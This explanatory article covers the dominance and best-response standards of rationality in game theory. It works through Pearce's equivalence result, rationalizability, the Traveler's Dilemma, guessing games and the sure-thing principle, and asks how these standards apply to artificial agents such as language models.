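# Do the dominance and best-response standards of rationality apply to artificial agents?

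## What is a dominated strategy, and what is a best response?

Game theory studies situations in which what each party gets depends on the others' choices as well as its own. Theorists still disagree about what a rational player would do in many games, but two basic standards are less disputed. Under the dominance standard, a player must not choose a dominated strategy, which is one that some other strategy would do better than whatever the other players did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, almost all theorists accept this standard as a minimum requirement of rationality. Under the best-response standard, a player must choose a best response, which is a strategy that does at least as well as any other given what the player believes the others will do.

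Theorists framed both standards for people, or at least for an idealised person. Bonanno (2015), in the textbook *Game Theory*, describes the traditional subject as interaction among intelligent, sophisticated individuals, but adds that in computer science the players are artificial agents. An artificial agent may be a fixed program, a learning algorithm or a language model. A fixed program follows rules that its author wrote in advance, like the entries in the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. A learning algorithm starts without a settled rule and shifts towards actions that have produced good results. Developers train a language model to predict text, then train it further to answer, reason and act. Recent studies usually test language models. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, a set of tests of cooperation among language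 models, note that researchers have to build a rule-based or learning agent for one particular set-up, whereas a language model can read a description of almost any game and play it.

None of these agents has to deliberate to count as a player. In game theory, an agent "chooses" an action if it takes that action when another was available, and even a ten-line program can do that. It is less clear whether such a program has beliefs, which the best-response standard requires.

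### Players, strategies and payoffs

A game in its simplest form consists of players, a set of strategies, or options, for each player, and a payoff function for each player that assigns a number to every combination of the players' strategies. A pure strategy picks one action. A mixed strategy picks among actions with set probabilities, such as heads 60% of the time and tails 40%, and its payoff is the average of those actions' payoffs, weighted by the probabilities.

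The players choose simultaneously, meaning that each chooses without knowing what the others have chosen. Two firms that settle their marketing plans months apart are still in a simultaneous game if neither has found out what the other decided. The examples that follow are also all one-shot games, which are played only once, so the players have no later chance to reward or punish each other.

The payoff numbers represent utility, which is how good an outcome is for the player, counting everything the player cares about. They are not sums of money, even when money is all that changes hands. Bonanno illustrates this with the British television show *Golden Balls*, in which two contestants, Sarah and Steven, each secretly pick a ball marked "split" or "steal". If both split, each gets $50,000. If only one steals, that player gets $100,000 and the other gets nothing. If both steal, neither gets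 anything.

Whether Sarah should steal depends on her preferences as well as the prizes. If she cares only about her own winnings, she should steal, since stealing never leaves her with less money and doubles her winnings if Steven splits. But suppose she likes the even split best and, when she gets nothing herself, would rather Steven take the money than nobody. Then splitting is better for her whatever Steven does, even though the prizes are the same. Bonanno therefore calls the table of prizes a "game-frame", which becomes a game only when someone adds the players' preferences over the outcomes. Those preferences can concern almost anything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* mentions being the winner and feeling guilt alongside cash.

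Many economists infer an agent's payoffs from its behaviour, following Paul Samuelson, who in 1938 redefined utility as, roughly, whatever an agent's behaviour suggests it consistently acts to make more probable. The definition appeals partly because it fits a bee or a firm as well as a person. But if an agent keeps picking an option that looks dominated, someone defending its rationality can always reply that its real payoffs were different from the ones in the table. So a test of either standard needs a separate reason to think that the stated payoffs are the agent's own.

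### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known game in game theory, the dominance standard leads both players to a result that neither likes. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher usually get credit for the game. In early 1950, at the RAND Corporation, they persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the story that gave the game its name came from the mathematician Albert Tucker. A prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each a deal. Each is better off confessing whatever the other does, but both do worse if both confess than if both stay silent. Staying silent is called "cooperating" (with the other prisoner, not with the prosecutor), and confessing is called "defecting".

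With numbers for payoffs, the game looks like this. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Row therefore does better by defecting, whatever Column does. The same is true for Column, whose payoffs are the second numbers. Column gets 3 rather than 2 by defecting if Row cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if Row defects. Defecting therefore strictly dominates cooperating for both players. If both defect, each gets 1, but each would have got 2 if both had cooperated.

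Row could work this out from its own payoffs, without knowing anything about Column, not even whether Column is rational. The exact figures don't matter either, as long as a player does best by defecting alone, second best under mutual cooperation, third best under mutual defection and worst by cooperating alone. The figures 3, 2, 1 and 0 make the structure easy to see because, as Tewolde and colleagues note when using the same table, a player who cooperates gives up 1 to give the other player 2.

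Unselfish players can also reach the bad result of a Prisoner's Dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on game theory gives the example of two saints, one devoted to feeding the children of Calcutta and the other to feeding the children of Bogotá. An aid agency asks each to nominate a city. It will give most if they name the same city, less if each names the other's city, and least if each names her own. Whatever the other does, each saint gets more for her own cause by naming her own city, but if both do so, both causes get less than if each had named the other's. If the players did care about each other's results, the payoffs would already include that concern, and the game might no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

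### Strict and weak dominance

In the formal definitions, *u*(*s*, *t*) is a player's payoff when that player uses strategy *s* and the others use *t*, a list of one strategy for each of them.

- *s* **strictly dominates** *s′* if *u*(*s*, *t*) > *u*(*s′*, *t*) for every *t*.
- *s* **weakly dominates** *s′* if *u*(*s*, *t*) ≥ *u*(*s′*, *t*) for every *t*, and *u*(*s*, *t*) > *u*(*s′*, *t*) for at least one *t*.

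One strategy strictly dominates another if it does better in every case, and weakly dominates it if it never does worse and sometimes does better. The second strategy is then called strictly or weakly dominated.

A mixed strategy can dominate an action that no pure strategy dominates. Suppose a player has three actions, A, B and C, and the opponent has two. A yields a payoff of 3 against the opponent's first action and 0 against the second, B yields 0 and 3, and C yields 1 against both. Neither A nor B beats C in both cases, but tossing a fair coin between A and B yields 1.5 on average against either action, so C is strictly dominated. Nash (1951) observed in *Non-Cooperative Games* that it is enough to check the opponents' pure strategies, because the payoff against a mixture is an average of the payoffs against its parts.

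A small game from Apt (2011), in *A Primer on Strategic Games*, separates weak dominance from strict:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the column player chooses Left, Top and Bottom both give the row player 1. If the column player chooses Right, Top gives 1 and Bottom gives 0. Top therefore weakly dominates Bottom, but does not strictly dominate it, because the two tie against Left. A row player who is certain of Left loses nothing by choosing Bottom, but one who gives Right even a 1% chance loses 0.01 on average. Likewise, stealing only weakly dominates splitting for the selfish version of Sarah, because if Steven steals she gets nothing whichever ball she picks.

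Apt thinks a rational player will clearly not choose a strictly dominated strategy, but that whether the same is true of weakly dominated strategies is "a more subtle issue". The dominance standard that most theorists accept covers only strict dominance.

### Beliefs and best responses

In many games no strategy dominates any other, and the dominance standard then rules nothing out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) uses a coordination game, often called HiLo, in which Ann and Bob both want to match and both prefer one way of matching to the other:

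| | Bob: Left | Bob: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: Up** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann: Down** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Up is better for Ann if Bob goes Left, and Down is better if Bob goes Right, so what she should do depends on what she expects him to do. A *belief* assigns a probability *p*(*t*) to each combination *t* of strategies the other players might choose, with the probabilities adding up to 1. The *expected payoff* of a strategy *s* is the sum of *p*(*t*) × *u*(*s*, *t*) over every *t*. A *best response* to a belief is a strategy whose expected payoff is at least as high as that of every other strategy open to the player.

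Suppose Ann gives Left a probability of 1/4 and Right a probability of 3/4. Then:

- Up has an expected payoff of 1/4 × 2 + 3/4 × 0 = 0.5.
- Down has an expected payoff of 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 0.75.

Down is her best response, even though the outcome both players like most requires her to play Up. If she thought Left and Right equally likely, Up would have an expected payoff of 1 and Down 0.5, so Up would be her best response. Her best response switches from Down to Up as the probability of Left rises past 1/3. At exactly 1/3, both strategies have an expected payoff of 2/3, so Up, Down and any mixture of the two are all best responses. This is why we say *a* best response rather than *the* best response.

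A ranking of outcomes is enough to check whether one pure strategy dominates another, but finding best responses (or dominance by mixtures) also requires knowing how much better one outcome is than another. If the 2s in the table were 10s, Ann would rank the outcomes exactly as before, but with a 1/4 chance of Left, Up would be worth 2.5 and Down 0.75, so her best response would change to Up.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, let *p* be the probability that the other player cooperates. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 2*p*, and defecting has an expected payoff of 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*. Defecting is better by 1 at every value of *p*, so no belief makes cooperating a best response. More generally, a strictly dominated strategy is never a best response. The calculation uses the same *p* for both options, so it assumes that the other player's choice is independent of one's own.

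### Nash equilibrium, and beliefs that turn out wrong

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player could gain by switching alone. The Prisoner's Dilemma has one equilibrium, mutual defection. Ann and Bob's game has two in pure strategies (Up with Left, and Down with Right) and a third in which Ann goes Up with probability 1/3 and Bob goes Left with probability 1/3. Some games have none in pure strategies. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, the only equilibrium is for both to choose heads or tails at random with equal chances. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one equilibrium if players may mix. A strictly dominated strategy never appears in an equilibrium, but a weakly dominated one can, as in the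 equilibrium of Bottom with Left in Apt's game.

Players can all choose best responses without being in equilibrium. In an equilibrium, each player's strategy is best against what the others actually do, whereas the best-response standard requires only that it be best against what the player *believes* they will do. Suppose Ann is certain that Bob will go Right, so she goes Down, and Bob is certain that Ann will go Up, so he goes Left. Both get 0, the worst result in the table, even though each has chosen a best response.

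A choice that is not a best response can also turn out well. Suppose Ann thinks Bob is equally likely to play Left or Right, but she plays Down and Bob plays Right. She gets 1, whereas Up would have given her 0. She still failed to choose a best response, because Up had the higher expected payoff given her beliefs.

The best-response standard evaluates a player's choice given the player's belief, whatever the basis for that belief. Ann's certainty about Bob could have come from long acquaintance or from a horoscope, and it would make no difference to whether Down was a best response. Economists have a separate requirement for beliefs, called "rational expectations", under which, roughly, a player's beliefs must make statistically accurate use of all the information the player has. A player can satisfy either requirement without the other. Someone testing an agent can therefore detect a strictly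 dominated choice from the payoff table and the agent's move alone, but a low score does not show that the agent failed to best-respond. Showing that failure requires some evidence of what the agent believed when it chose.

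## Which choices does each standard rule out?

An agent fails the best-response standard, whatever it believes, if it chooses a strategy that is not a best response to any belief. In *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, Pearce (1984) showed that in a game with finitely many players and strategies, these are exactly the strategies that are strictly dominated by another strategy, pure or mixed. Someone who knows only an agent's payoffs and its choice will therefore rule out the same strategies under either standard.

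Battigalli (2026) notes in *Justifiability and Dominance* that Pearce was not the first to discover this. The statistician Abraham Wald had proved a related result in the 1940s.

### Why the two standards meet

One half of the proof shows that a strictly dominated strategy is never a best response. Suppose *s* strictly dominates *s′*, and take any belief *p* about the others' strategies. For each combination *t* of those strategies, *u*(*s*, *t*) is greater than *u*(*s′*, *t*), so *p*(*t*) × *u*(*s*, *t*) is greater than *p*(*t*) × *u*(*s′*, *t*) if *p*(*t*) is positive, and both products are zero if *p*(*t*) is zero. The probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is positive. Adding up over every *t* therefore gives *s* a higher expected payoff than *s′*, so *s′* is not a best response to *p*.

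The converse is more surprising. A strategy might lose to one rival under some beliefs and to a different rival under others, and it is not obvious that any single strategy then beats it in every case. The earlier game with actions A, B and C is an example. Let *q* be the probability of the opponent's first action:

| | Against first action | Against second action | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
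| **A** | 3 | 0 | 3*q* |
| **B** | 0 | 3 | 3 − 3*q* |
| **C** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A yields at least 1.5 if *q* is 1/2 or more, and B yields more than 1.5 if *q* is less than 1/2. C is therefore never a best response, and tossing a coin to choose between A and B beats it in every case.

If C's payoff is raised to 2 in both columns, C becomes a best response for any belief *q* from 1/3 to 2/3, because A yields more than 2 only if *q* is above 2/3, and B only if *q* is below 1/3. C would still never be best if the player knew the opponent's action, since either A or B would give 3. C is also no longer strictly dominated, because the two payoffs of any mixture of A and B add up to 3 and so cannot both exceed 2. Neither standard therefore rules out choosing C as a hedge.

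A picture shows why the converse holds in general. Each strategy is a point, with its payoff against the opponent's first action on the horizontal axis and its payoff against the second on the vertical axis. The mixtures of A, B and C fill the triangle between their three points. A strategy strictly dominates C if its point lies both above C and to the right of it. If no point in the triangle does, then the triangle and the region above and to the right of C are convex sets (sets without dents or holes) that do not overlap, so the separating hyperplane theorem guarantees a straight line between them. The line passes through C and cannot slope upwards, or it would cut into that region. Such a line corresponds to a belief *q* under which all the points on it have the same expected payoff. Every available strategy lies on the line or below it, so C is a best response to *q*. The same argument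 works in more dimensions when the opponent has more actions.

Pearce's own proof used von Neumann's minimax theorem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* sets out a version of it. The proof considers a contest in which the player picks a replacement for C, an adversary picks the opponent's mixture, and the player's score is how much more the replacement earns than C. If C is not a best response to any belief, a player who sees the adversary's mixture first can always score above zero. By the minimax theorem, the player can then also fix one mixture in advance that scores above zero whatever the adversary does, and that mixture strictly dominates C.

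Long (2024), in *Rationalizability, Iterated Dominance, and the Theorems of Radon and Carathéodory*, proved that in a two-player game the dominating mixture never needs to include more strategies than the opponent has actions. For example, a player with ten actions facing an opponent with four needs to mix at most four of the ten. A program can look for the mixture by linear programming, though the computation grows with the size of the game.

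### Three or more players

With several opponents, Pearce's result holds only if a player's belief may treat their choices as correlated. Suppose Ann chooses Up or Down, Bob chooses Left or Right, and a third player, Carol, chooses among four options. Her payoffs, adapted from an exercise set at Columbia University, are:

| | Up, Left | Up, Right | Down, Left | Down, Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
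| **W** | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **X** | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| **Y** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| **Z** | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If Carol thinks that Ann and Bob will play either Up and Left or Down and Right, with equal chances, then X yields 6, W and Y yield 5, and Z yields 4. X is her best response, so nothing strictly dominates it.

But if she has to treat their choices as independent, she cannot give a high probability to both of those pairs without also giving some to Up with Right and Down with Left. If she thinks each player is equally likely to go either way, every pair has a probability of 1/4 and X yields only 3, which is less than Z. X yields more if she thinks Up and Left are more likely, but by the time it yields as much as Z, W yields more than either. The same happens with Y if she thinks Down and Right are more likely. So no belief that treats their choices as independent makes X a best response,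 even though nothing strictly dominates it.

Carol's beliefs about Ann and Bob can be correlated even if the two don't communicate. She may think that both follow the same advice, though she doesn't know what it is, or that both run the same program.

### What players can rule out about each other

So far each player has needed to consider only its own payoffs. A player who also knows the others' payoffs, and believes that the others are rational, can often rule out more. Suppose Ann and Bob play this game:

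| | Bob: Left | Bob: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: Up** | 3, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Ann: Down** | 1, 0 | 0, 2 |

For Ann, Up strictly dominates Down. Neither of Bob's strategies dominates the other, since Left is better for him against Up and Right is better against Down. But if Bob expects Ann to avoid strictly dominated strategies, he expects Up and should choose Left. If he doubted her rationality enough to give Down a probability above 1/3, Right would be his best response.

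In iterated elimination of strictly dominated strategies, theorists delete every strictly dominated strategy, then delete any that have become strictly dominated in the smaller game, and continue until no strictly dominated strategies remain. The order of deletion does not affect which strategies are left. The proof in Duke University's *Notes for recitation, April 6* relies on the fact that a dominated strategy stays dominated when others are deleted. If strategy A dominates B, and A is deleted because C dominates it, then C also dominates B.

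Pearce and, independently, Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, called a strategy *rationalizable* if it is a best response to a belief about the other players' strategies. That belief must give probability only to strategies that are themselves best responses to beliefs of this kind, and so on without end. According to Dekel and Siniscalchi (2015), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, both men originally required a player's beliefs about different opponents to be independent. If beliefs may be correlated, the rationalizable strategies are exactly those that survive iterated elimination.

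Iterated elimination assumes that players are rational and that there is *common belief in rationality*, meaning that everyone believes that everyone is rational, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on. Tan and Werlang, among others, proved in the 1980s that players who meet both conditions choose strategies that survive iterated elimination. Dekel and Siniscalchi compare the assumption to perfect competition in economics, which is a useful benchmark that nobody intends as an accurate description.

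Even this strong assumption often rules out nothing. In matching pennies, suppose Ann wins if the coins match and Bob wins if they differ. Dean (2017), in *Rationalizability*, traces a chain of beliefs that justifies Ann's choosing heads. She expects Bob to choose heads because she thinks he expects tails from her. She thinks he expects tails because he thinks she expects tails from him, as she would if she thought he expected heads from her. The chain has then returned to Ann choosing heads, so it can repeat forever. A similar chain justifies any choice by either player, although one of them must lose each round. In Bernheim's view, rationality alone gives no reason to discard any rationalizable strategy.

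### The Traveler's Dilemma

Iterated elimination becomes much more controversial in the Traveler's Dilemma, which the economist Kaushik Basu devised in 1994. An airline has damaged two travellers' identical antiques. The manager asks each traveller to name a price, in whole dollars, without consulting the other. If they name the same price, each gets that amount. If not, the manager treats the lower price as the true one, paying $2 more than that to the traveller who named it and $2 less to the other. Basu allowed prices from 2 to 100, but a range of 2 to 5 is enough to show the reasoning. The row player's payoffs, if money is all that matters, are:

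| | Other claims 2 | Other claims 3 | Other claims 4 | Other claims 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claim 2** | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Claim 3** | 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| **Claim 4** | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| **Claim 5** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

Claiming 4 is never worse than claiming 5 and is better if the other traveller claims 4 or 5, so 4 weakly dominates 5. If we delete 5 for both travellers, 3 weakly dominates 4. If we then delete 4 for both, only 2 and 3 are left. Those two claims form a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which claiming 2 corresponds to defecting and strictly dominates claiming 3. Both travellers therefore claim 2, though each would have got 5 if both had claimed 5. With Basu's original range, the same reasoning rules out every claim from 100 down to 3.

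Theorists have a general reason to distrust arguments that iterate *weak* dominance. A player has a reason to avoid a weakly dominated strategy only if it gives some probability to the cases in which that strategy does worse. Iteration may then delete those very cases. Halpern and Pass (2008), in *Iterated Regret Minimization*, quote a standard textbook that makes this objection, and describe one reply, which is to treat deleted strategies as infinitely unlikely rather than impossible. Besides, the result can depend on the order of deletion, as in a small game from a lecture at the University of Edinburgh:

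| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 5, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Middle** | 6, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 6, 4 | 4, 4 |

Bottom weakly dominates both Top and Middle. If we delete Top first, Right weakly dominates Left for the column player. We then delete Left and Middle, and the row player gets 4. If we delete Middle first, Left weakly dominates Right, and the row player gets 6.

In the Traveler's Dilemma, however, strict dominance is enough if mixtures are allowed. Claiming 4 with probability 3/4 and 2 with probability 1/4 yields 0.5, 1.75, 4 and 5.5 against the other traveller's four claims, which is more in every case than the 0, 1, 2 and 5 from claiming 5. So 5 is strictly dominated. Once 5 is eliminated, an even mixture of 2 and 3 strictly dominates 4. Halpern and Pass say both that 2 is the only rationalizable claim and that no claim is strictly dominated. Given Pearce's result, only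 the first statement can be right. Rejecting the conclusion that the travellers will claim 2 requires questioning the assumption of common belief in rationality, or the assumption that they care only about money.

Most experts in one study of the Traveler's Dilemma claimed far more than the minimum. For *Experts Playing the Traveler's Dilemma*, Becker, Carter and Naeve (2005) invited members of the Game Theory Society to play a version with claims from 2 to 100, and 51 entered. One entrant, picked at random, would win $20 for every dollar of their average payoff. Of the 45 who chose a single claim, three claimed 2, 23 claimed between 95 and 99, and ten claimed 100. Against this field, a claim of 97 did best, averaging $85.09, while a claim of 2 averaged $3.92.

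The ten who claimed 100 chose a strictly dominated strategy, at least if they cared only about their own winnings. Those who claimed 97 did not, and 97 was a best response for a player who accurately predicted the others' claims. In *On Rationality in the Traveler's Dilemma*, Moro, Auday and Tohmé (2018) point out that previous attempts to explain such choices as rational all weaken the players' belief in each other's rationality. They find this unsatisfying for experts who knew they were facing experts. But an expert can follow the argument for claiming 2 and still doubt that the others will act on it, and here the doubt was correct.

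Basu goes further in his own objection, arguing in Scientific American's *The Traveler's Dilemma* that even clever, ruthless players who want only money would keep choosing large numbers, and would be right to. He admits he cannot make this precise, because any definite set of "large numbers" has a highest member, which both players would have reason to undercut. He also describes an experiment by Monica Capra and colleagues, who let students claim between 80 and 200 cents. The average claim was 180 cents when the bonus and penalty were 5 cents, and 120 cents when they were 80 cents. The rationalizable claim is 80 cents in both cases, so something the theory leaves out was affecting what people did.

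### The guessing game

Researchers often use the guessing game to measure how many steps of this kind of reasoning a player takes. Each player picks a number, usually from 0 to 100, and the one closest to a set fraction of the average guess, usually two-thirds, wins a fixed prize. Players who tie share it. A player who expects an average of 50 should guess about 33, one who expects the others to reason that way should guess about 22, and further steps lead towards zero. A lower guess suggests more steps of reasoning, and researchers have applied the same measure to language models.

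Which guesses rationalizability rules out depends on the details of the game. Seel and Tsakas (2017), in *Rationalizability and Nash equilibria in guessing games*, consider a 1981 contest with 2,898 entrants and a target of two-thirds of the average. If guesses must be whole numbers, only 0 and 1 are rationalizable. Eliminating the other guesses again requires mixtures. A guess of 99 does not strictly dominate 100, because both usually lose, but a mixture that mostly picks 99 and occasionally picks lower numbers does. With a target of four-thirds of the average and 15 to 18 players, as in one well-known experiment, every guess is rationalizable.

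A guess also depends on how the player expects the others to guess. *Rational Reasoning or Adaptive Behavior?* (Grosskopf and Nagel, 2007) observes that nobody can tell from a guess whether a player can think only three steps ahead or is fully rational and thinks that the others stop at two. In one newspaper's contest, almost half of the readers who sent in comments argued that zero was the equilibrium, but 80% of these readers chose another number because they expected others to do so.

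With only two players, this ambiguity largely disappears. The target is two-thirds of the midpoint between the guesses, so the lower guess is always closer. A guess of zero therefore always wins or ties, and it weakly dominates every other guess. Strict dominance rules out only 100, though some papers wrongly say that zero strictly dominates every other guess. If the opponent guesses 50, for example, a guess of 10 wins the same prize as a guess of zero.

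In the two-player game, zero does at least as well as any other guess whatever the opponent does, so doubts about the opponent give a player no reason to avoid it. When Grosskopf and Nagel gave this game to 132 first-year students, only 13 chose zero in the first round. By the tenth round, 25 of the 34 students who saw their opponent's guesses were choosing zero, compared with 13 of the 52 who received no feedback. Grosskopf and Nagel conclude that most players had not worked out the dominance argument, and that those who reached zero mostly did so by adapting. Students who guessed above zero violated weak dominance, but they may still have been choosing a best response to what they expected. For example, 20 is a best response for a student who is certain that the opponent will guess higher.

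### How much each standard demands

The standards run roughly from the least demanding to the most:

| Standard | What a tester has to know | Allowed in the Traveler's Dilemma (2 to 5) | Allowed for Ann in HiLo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid strictly dominated strategies | The player's payoffs | 2, 3 or 4 | Up or Down |
| Best-respond to some belief | The player's payoffs | 2, 3 or 4 | Up or Down |
| Best-respond to one's actual belief | The player's payoffs and belief | Depends on the belief | Up if she gives Left at least 1/3, Down if at most 1/3 |
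| Play a rationalizable strategy | Every player's payoffs | 2 | Up or Down |
| Play an equilibrium | Every player's payoffs and strategy | 2 | A best response to Bob's strategy, if his is also one to hers |

Every one of these standards requires a player to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but they differ in other games and can't be strictly ranked. Pearce showed that avoiding strict dominance is equivalent to best-responding to some belief. Best-responding to one's actual belief is more demanding than either, but a player can do it without playing a rationalizable strategy, and vice versa. In the Traveller's Dilemma, a player who expects high claims and asks for 97 is best-responding with a strategy that is not rationalizable. A player who expects the same claims but asks for 2, because they once read that 2 is the correct answer, plays the rationalizable strategy but fails to best-respond.

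Equilibrium also requires the players' strategies to fit together, which usually means that their beliefs about each other must be correct. Down and Left, the mismatch in HiLo that left Ann and Bob with nothing, are both rationalizable, but together they are not an equilibrium. Dekel and Siniscalchi conclude that strategic reasoning alone cannot produce equilibrium, and that players learning what to expect from each other may often be a better explanation.

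## Why would a rational player have to meet these standards?

If both players defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, each gets 1, when each could have had 2 by both cooperating, so the claim that only defection is rational needs an argument. The first of three main arguments is to consider the other player's possible choices case by case. The second is to treat a game as an ordinary decision under uncertainty, where a rational agent maximizes its expected payoff. The game theorist Ken Binmore offers a third, that payoffs merely record what a player would choose, so choosing a dominated strategy is a contradiction.

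### Reasoning by cases

The case-by-case argument for defecting has four premises:

1. If the other player cooperates, I do better by defecting (3 rather than 2).
2. If the other player defects, I do better by defecting (1 rather than 0).
3. The other player will either cooperate or defect.
4. If I would prefer one option on learning that something is true, and would also prefer it on learning that it is false, I should prefer it when I don't know.

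Premise 4 is the *sure-thing principle*, which the statistician Leonard Savage made an axiom of his theory of rational choice in 1954. *A Unified Theory of Human Judgements and Decision-Making under Uncertainty* quotes the story behind it. A businessman considering buying a property believes that the next presidential election matters to his decision. He realizes that he would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would, so he concludes that he should buy now.

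The payoff table supplies the first two premises and nobody disputes the third, so whether the argument is sound depends on the sure-thing principle. The principle fails if the choice affects which case comes about. Suppose a student would rather spend tonight at the cinema than studying if she is going to pass tomorrow's exam, and also if she is going to fail it. She concludes that she should go to the cinema. Her mistake is to ignore that studying makes her more likely to pass.

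The principle therefore has to be limited to cases that don't depend on the choice. In *Rational Decisions*, Binmore (2009) builds a similar limit into decision theory as a whole. For example, a weather forecaster may treat "rain" and "no rain" as the possible states of the world, but not "my forecast is right" and "my forecast is wrong", because which of those is true depends on the forecast. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the suspects are in separate cells, so neither one's choice causes the other's. It is more controversial whether this lack of causal influence is enough when the players are so alike that each one's choice is evidence about the other's.

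Even with this limit, the principle supports only part of the dominance standard, because it does not rule out weakly dominated strategies. *Common Reasoning About Admissibility* (Bicchieri and Schulte, 1996) therefore adds strict coherence, which requires a player to start by giving every strategy of the others some positive probability. This requirement constrains the player's beliefs, and a player who is certain what an opponent will do does not meet it.

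Reasoning by cases also has a gap when only a mixture dominates a strategy. In the earlier game with actions A, B and C, a coin toss between A and B beats C only on average. If the opponent takes the first action, the player gets either 3 or 0 from the coin toss, and a cautious person might prefer the certain 1 from C. The coin toss is better in each case only if the player values a gamble at its average payoff, and reasoning by cases does not show that a rational player must do this.

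### When people don't know the other's choice

People sometimes violate the sure-thing principle in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through Uncertainty*, had students play a series of one-shot games, each against a different opponent. In some rounds, the experimenters told students that they had been randomly selected for a bonus and would learn the opponent's choice before making their own. The students therefore faced the same dilemma sometimes knowing that the opponent had defected, sometimes knowing that the opponent had cooperated, and sometimes not knowing what the opponent had chosen.

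Xin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect*, recently ran a similar experiment with 72 students. Each played 150 rounds, 50 in each form, supposedly against other people on the network, though the opponents did not exist. The rates of cooperation were:

| What the player knew | Shafir and Tversky | Xin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The other had defected | 3% | 19.9% |
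| The other had cooperated | 16% | 30.1% |
| Nothing about the other's choice | 37% | 35.9% |

In both experiments, people cooperated most when they did not know what the other had done. If everyone had followed the sure-thing principle, the cooperation rate without that knowledge would have been between the other two rates. The original figures also show that many individuals violated the principle. Even if the 3% and the 16% did not overlap, they would cover only 19% of the games. So in at least 18% of games, a student cooperated without knowing the other's choice but defected when told it, whichever it was.

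Concern for the other player does not explain why a student would defect when they know the other's choice but cooperate when they don't. A student who cares enough about the other's winnings to cooperate when unsure must find cooperating at least as good as defecting against one of the other player's two possible choices, and so has no reason to insist on defecting against both.

One explanation is that people don't think the cases through. Tversky and Shafir (1992), in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice Under Uncertainty*, suggest that someone may have one reason to choose an option if an event happens and another if it doesn't, and so have no clear reason to choose it while the event is uncertain. They also report that people follow the principle once they become aware of what they would prefer in each case. Xin and colleagues used response times to separate a player's initial leaning from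 the preference that develops during deliberation. Both changed with what the player knew, and the change in deliberation accounted for more of the effect.

Another possible explanation is wishful thinking, which *Eristic reasoning* lists among Shafir and Tversky's interpretations. A player who doesn't yet know the other's choice may feel that cooperating makes the other more likely to cooperate. Once the player knows that choice, there is nothing left to influence. A player who really believed in such a link would be rejecting the argument's assumption that the choices are independent, rather than failing to follow the argument.

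These results show that an agent can fail to take the step from "I would defect in either case" to "I will defect". They don't refute the sure-thing principle as a standard, just as mistakes in arithmetic don't refute arithmetic, and the fact that people accept the principle once they see how it applies counts in its favour.

### A game as ordinary uncertainty

The second argument comes from decision theory, which holds that a rational agent facing uncertainty assigns probabilities to the possible states of the world and takes the action with the highest expected utility. In a game, the other players' choices are part of that uncertain world, and the payoffs in the table are utilities. So a rational player chooses a best response to its beliefs about the other players, which is never a strictly dominated strategy.

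In *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, Bernheim presented his theory as a natural extension of widely accepted axioms for choice under uncertainty, and Pearce's theory has the same basis. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, expresses this view when he says that other people's acts, like natural disasters, are "just facts about an uncertain world".

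The argument requires payoffs that can sensibly be averaged. John von Neumann found a way to define such payoffs through choices between gambles, and Binmore (2007) explains his method in *Game Theory: A Very Short Introduction*. We offer the player a lottery between the best and worst outcomes, and raise the chance of the best until the player is indifferent between the lottery and the outcome being measured. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best outcome is worth 3 and the worst 0. Mutual cooperation is worth 2 if the player would be equally happy with a 2/3 chance of the best outcome and a 1/3 chance of the worst. This fills the gap left by reasoning by cases, because a player with such payoffs values a coin toss between A and B at the average of their payoffs.

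Savage derived the rule of maximizing expected utility from axioms, including the sure-thing principle. His argument also covers games in which no strategy dominates, but it does not independently support the dominance standard, because it gives someone who doubts the sure-thing principle no reason to accept its conclusion.

Unlike the weather, an opponent thinks about you, but this affects only what you should believe. If Bob tries to predict Ann, his choice depends on what he expects her to do, and she should take that into account when assigning probabilities to his choices. Her best choice is still the one with the highest expected payoff, so long as her actual decision does not alter his.

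### Too weak or too demanding?

If an opponent's choice is an uncertain fact like any other, decision theory puts few limits on what a player should believe about it. Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey accepted this in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982). They argued that a player should maximize expected utility given its own probabilities for the others' moves, and that no standard of rationality dictates how to arrive at those probabilities. The philosopher Isaac Levi writes in *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium* that, on their view, whether the other players are rational is an empirical question, and a player should use all the available evidence to answer it.

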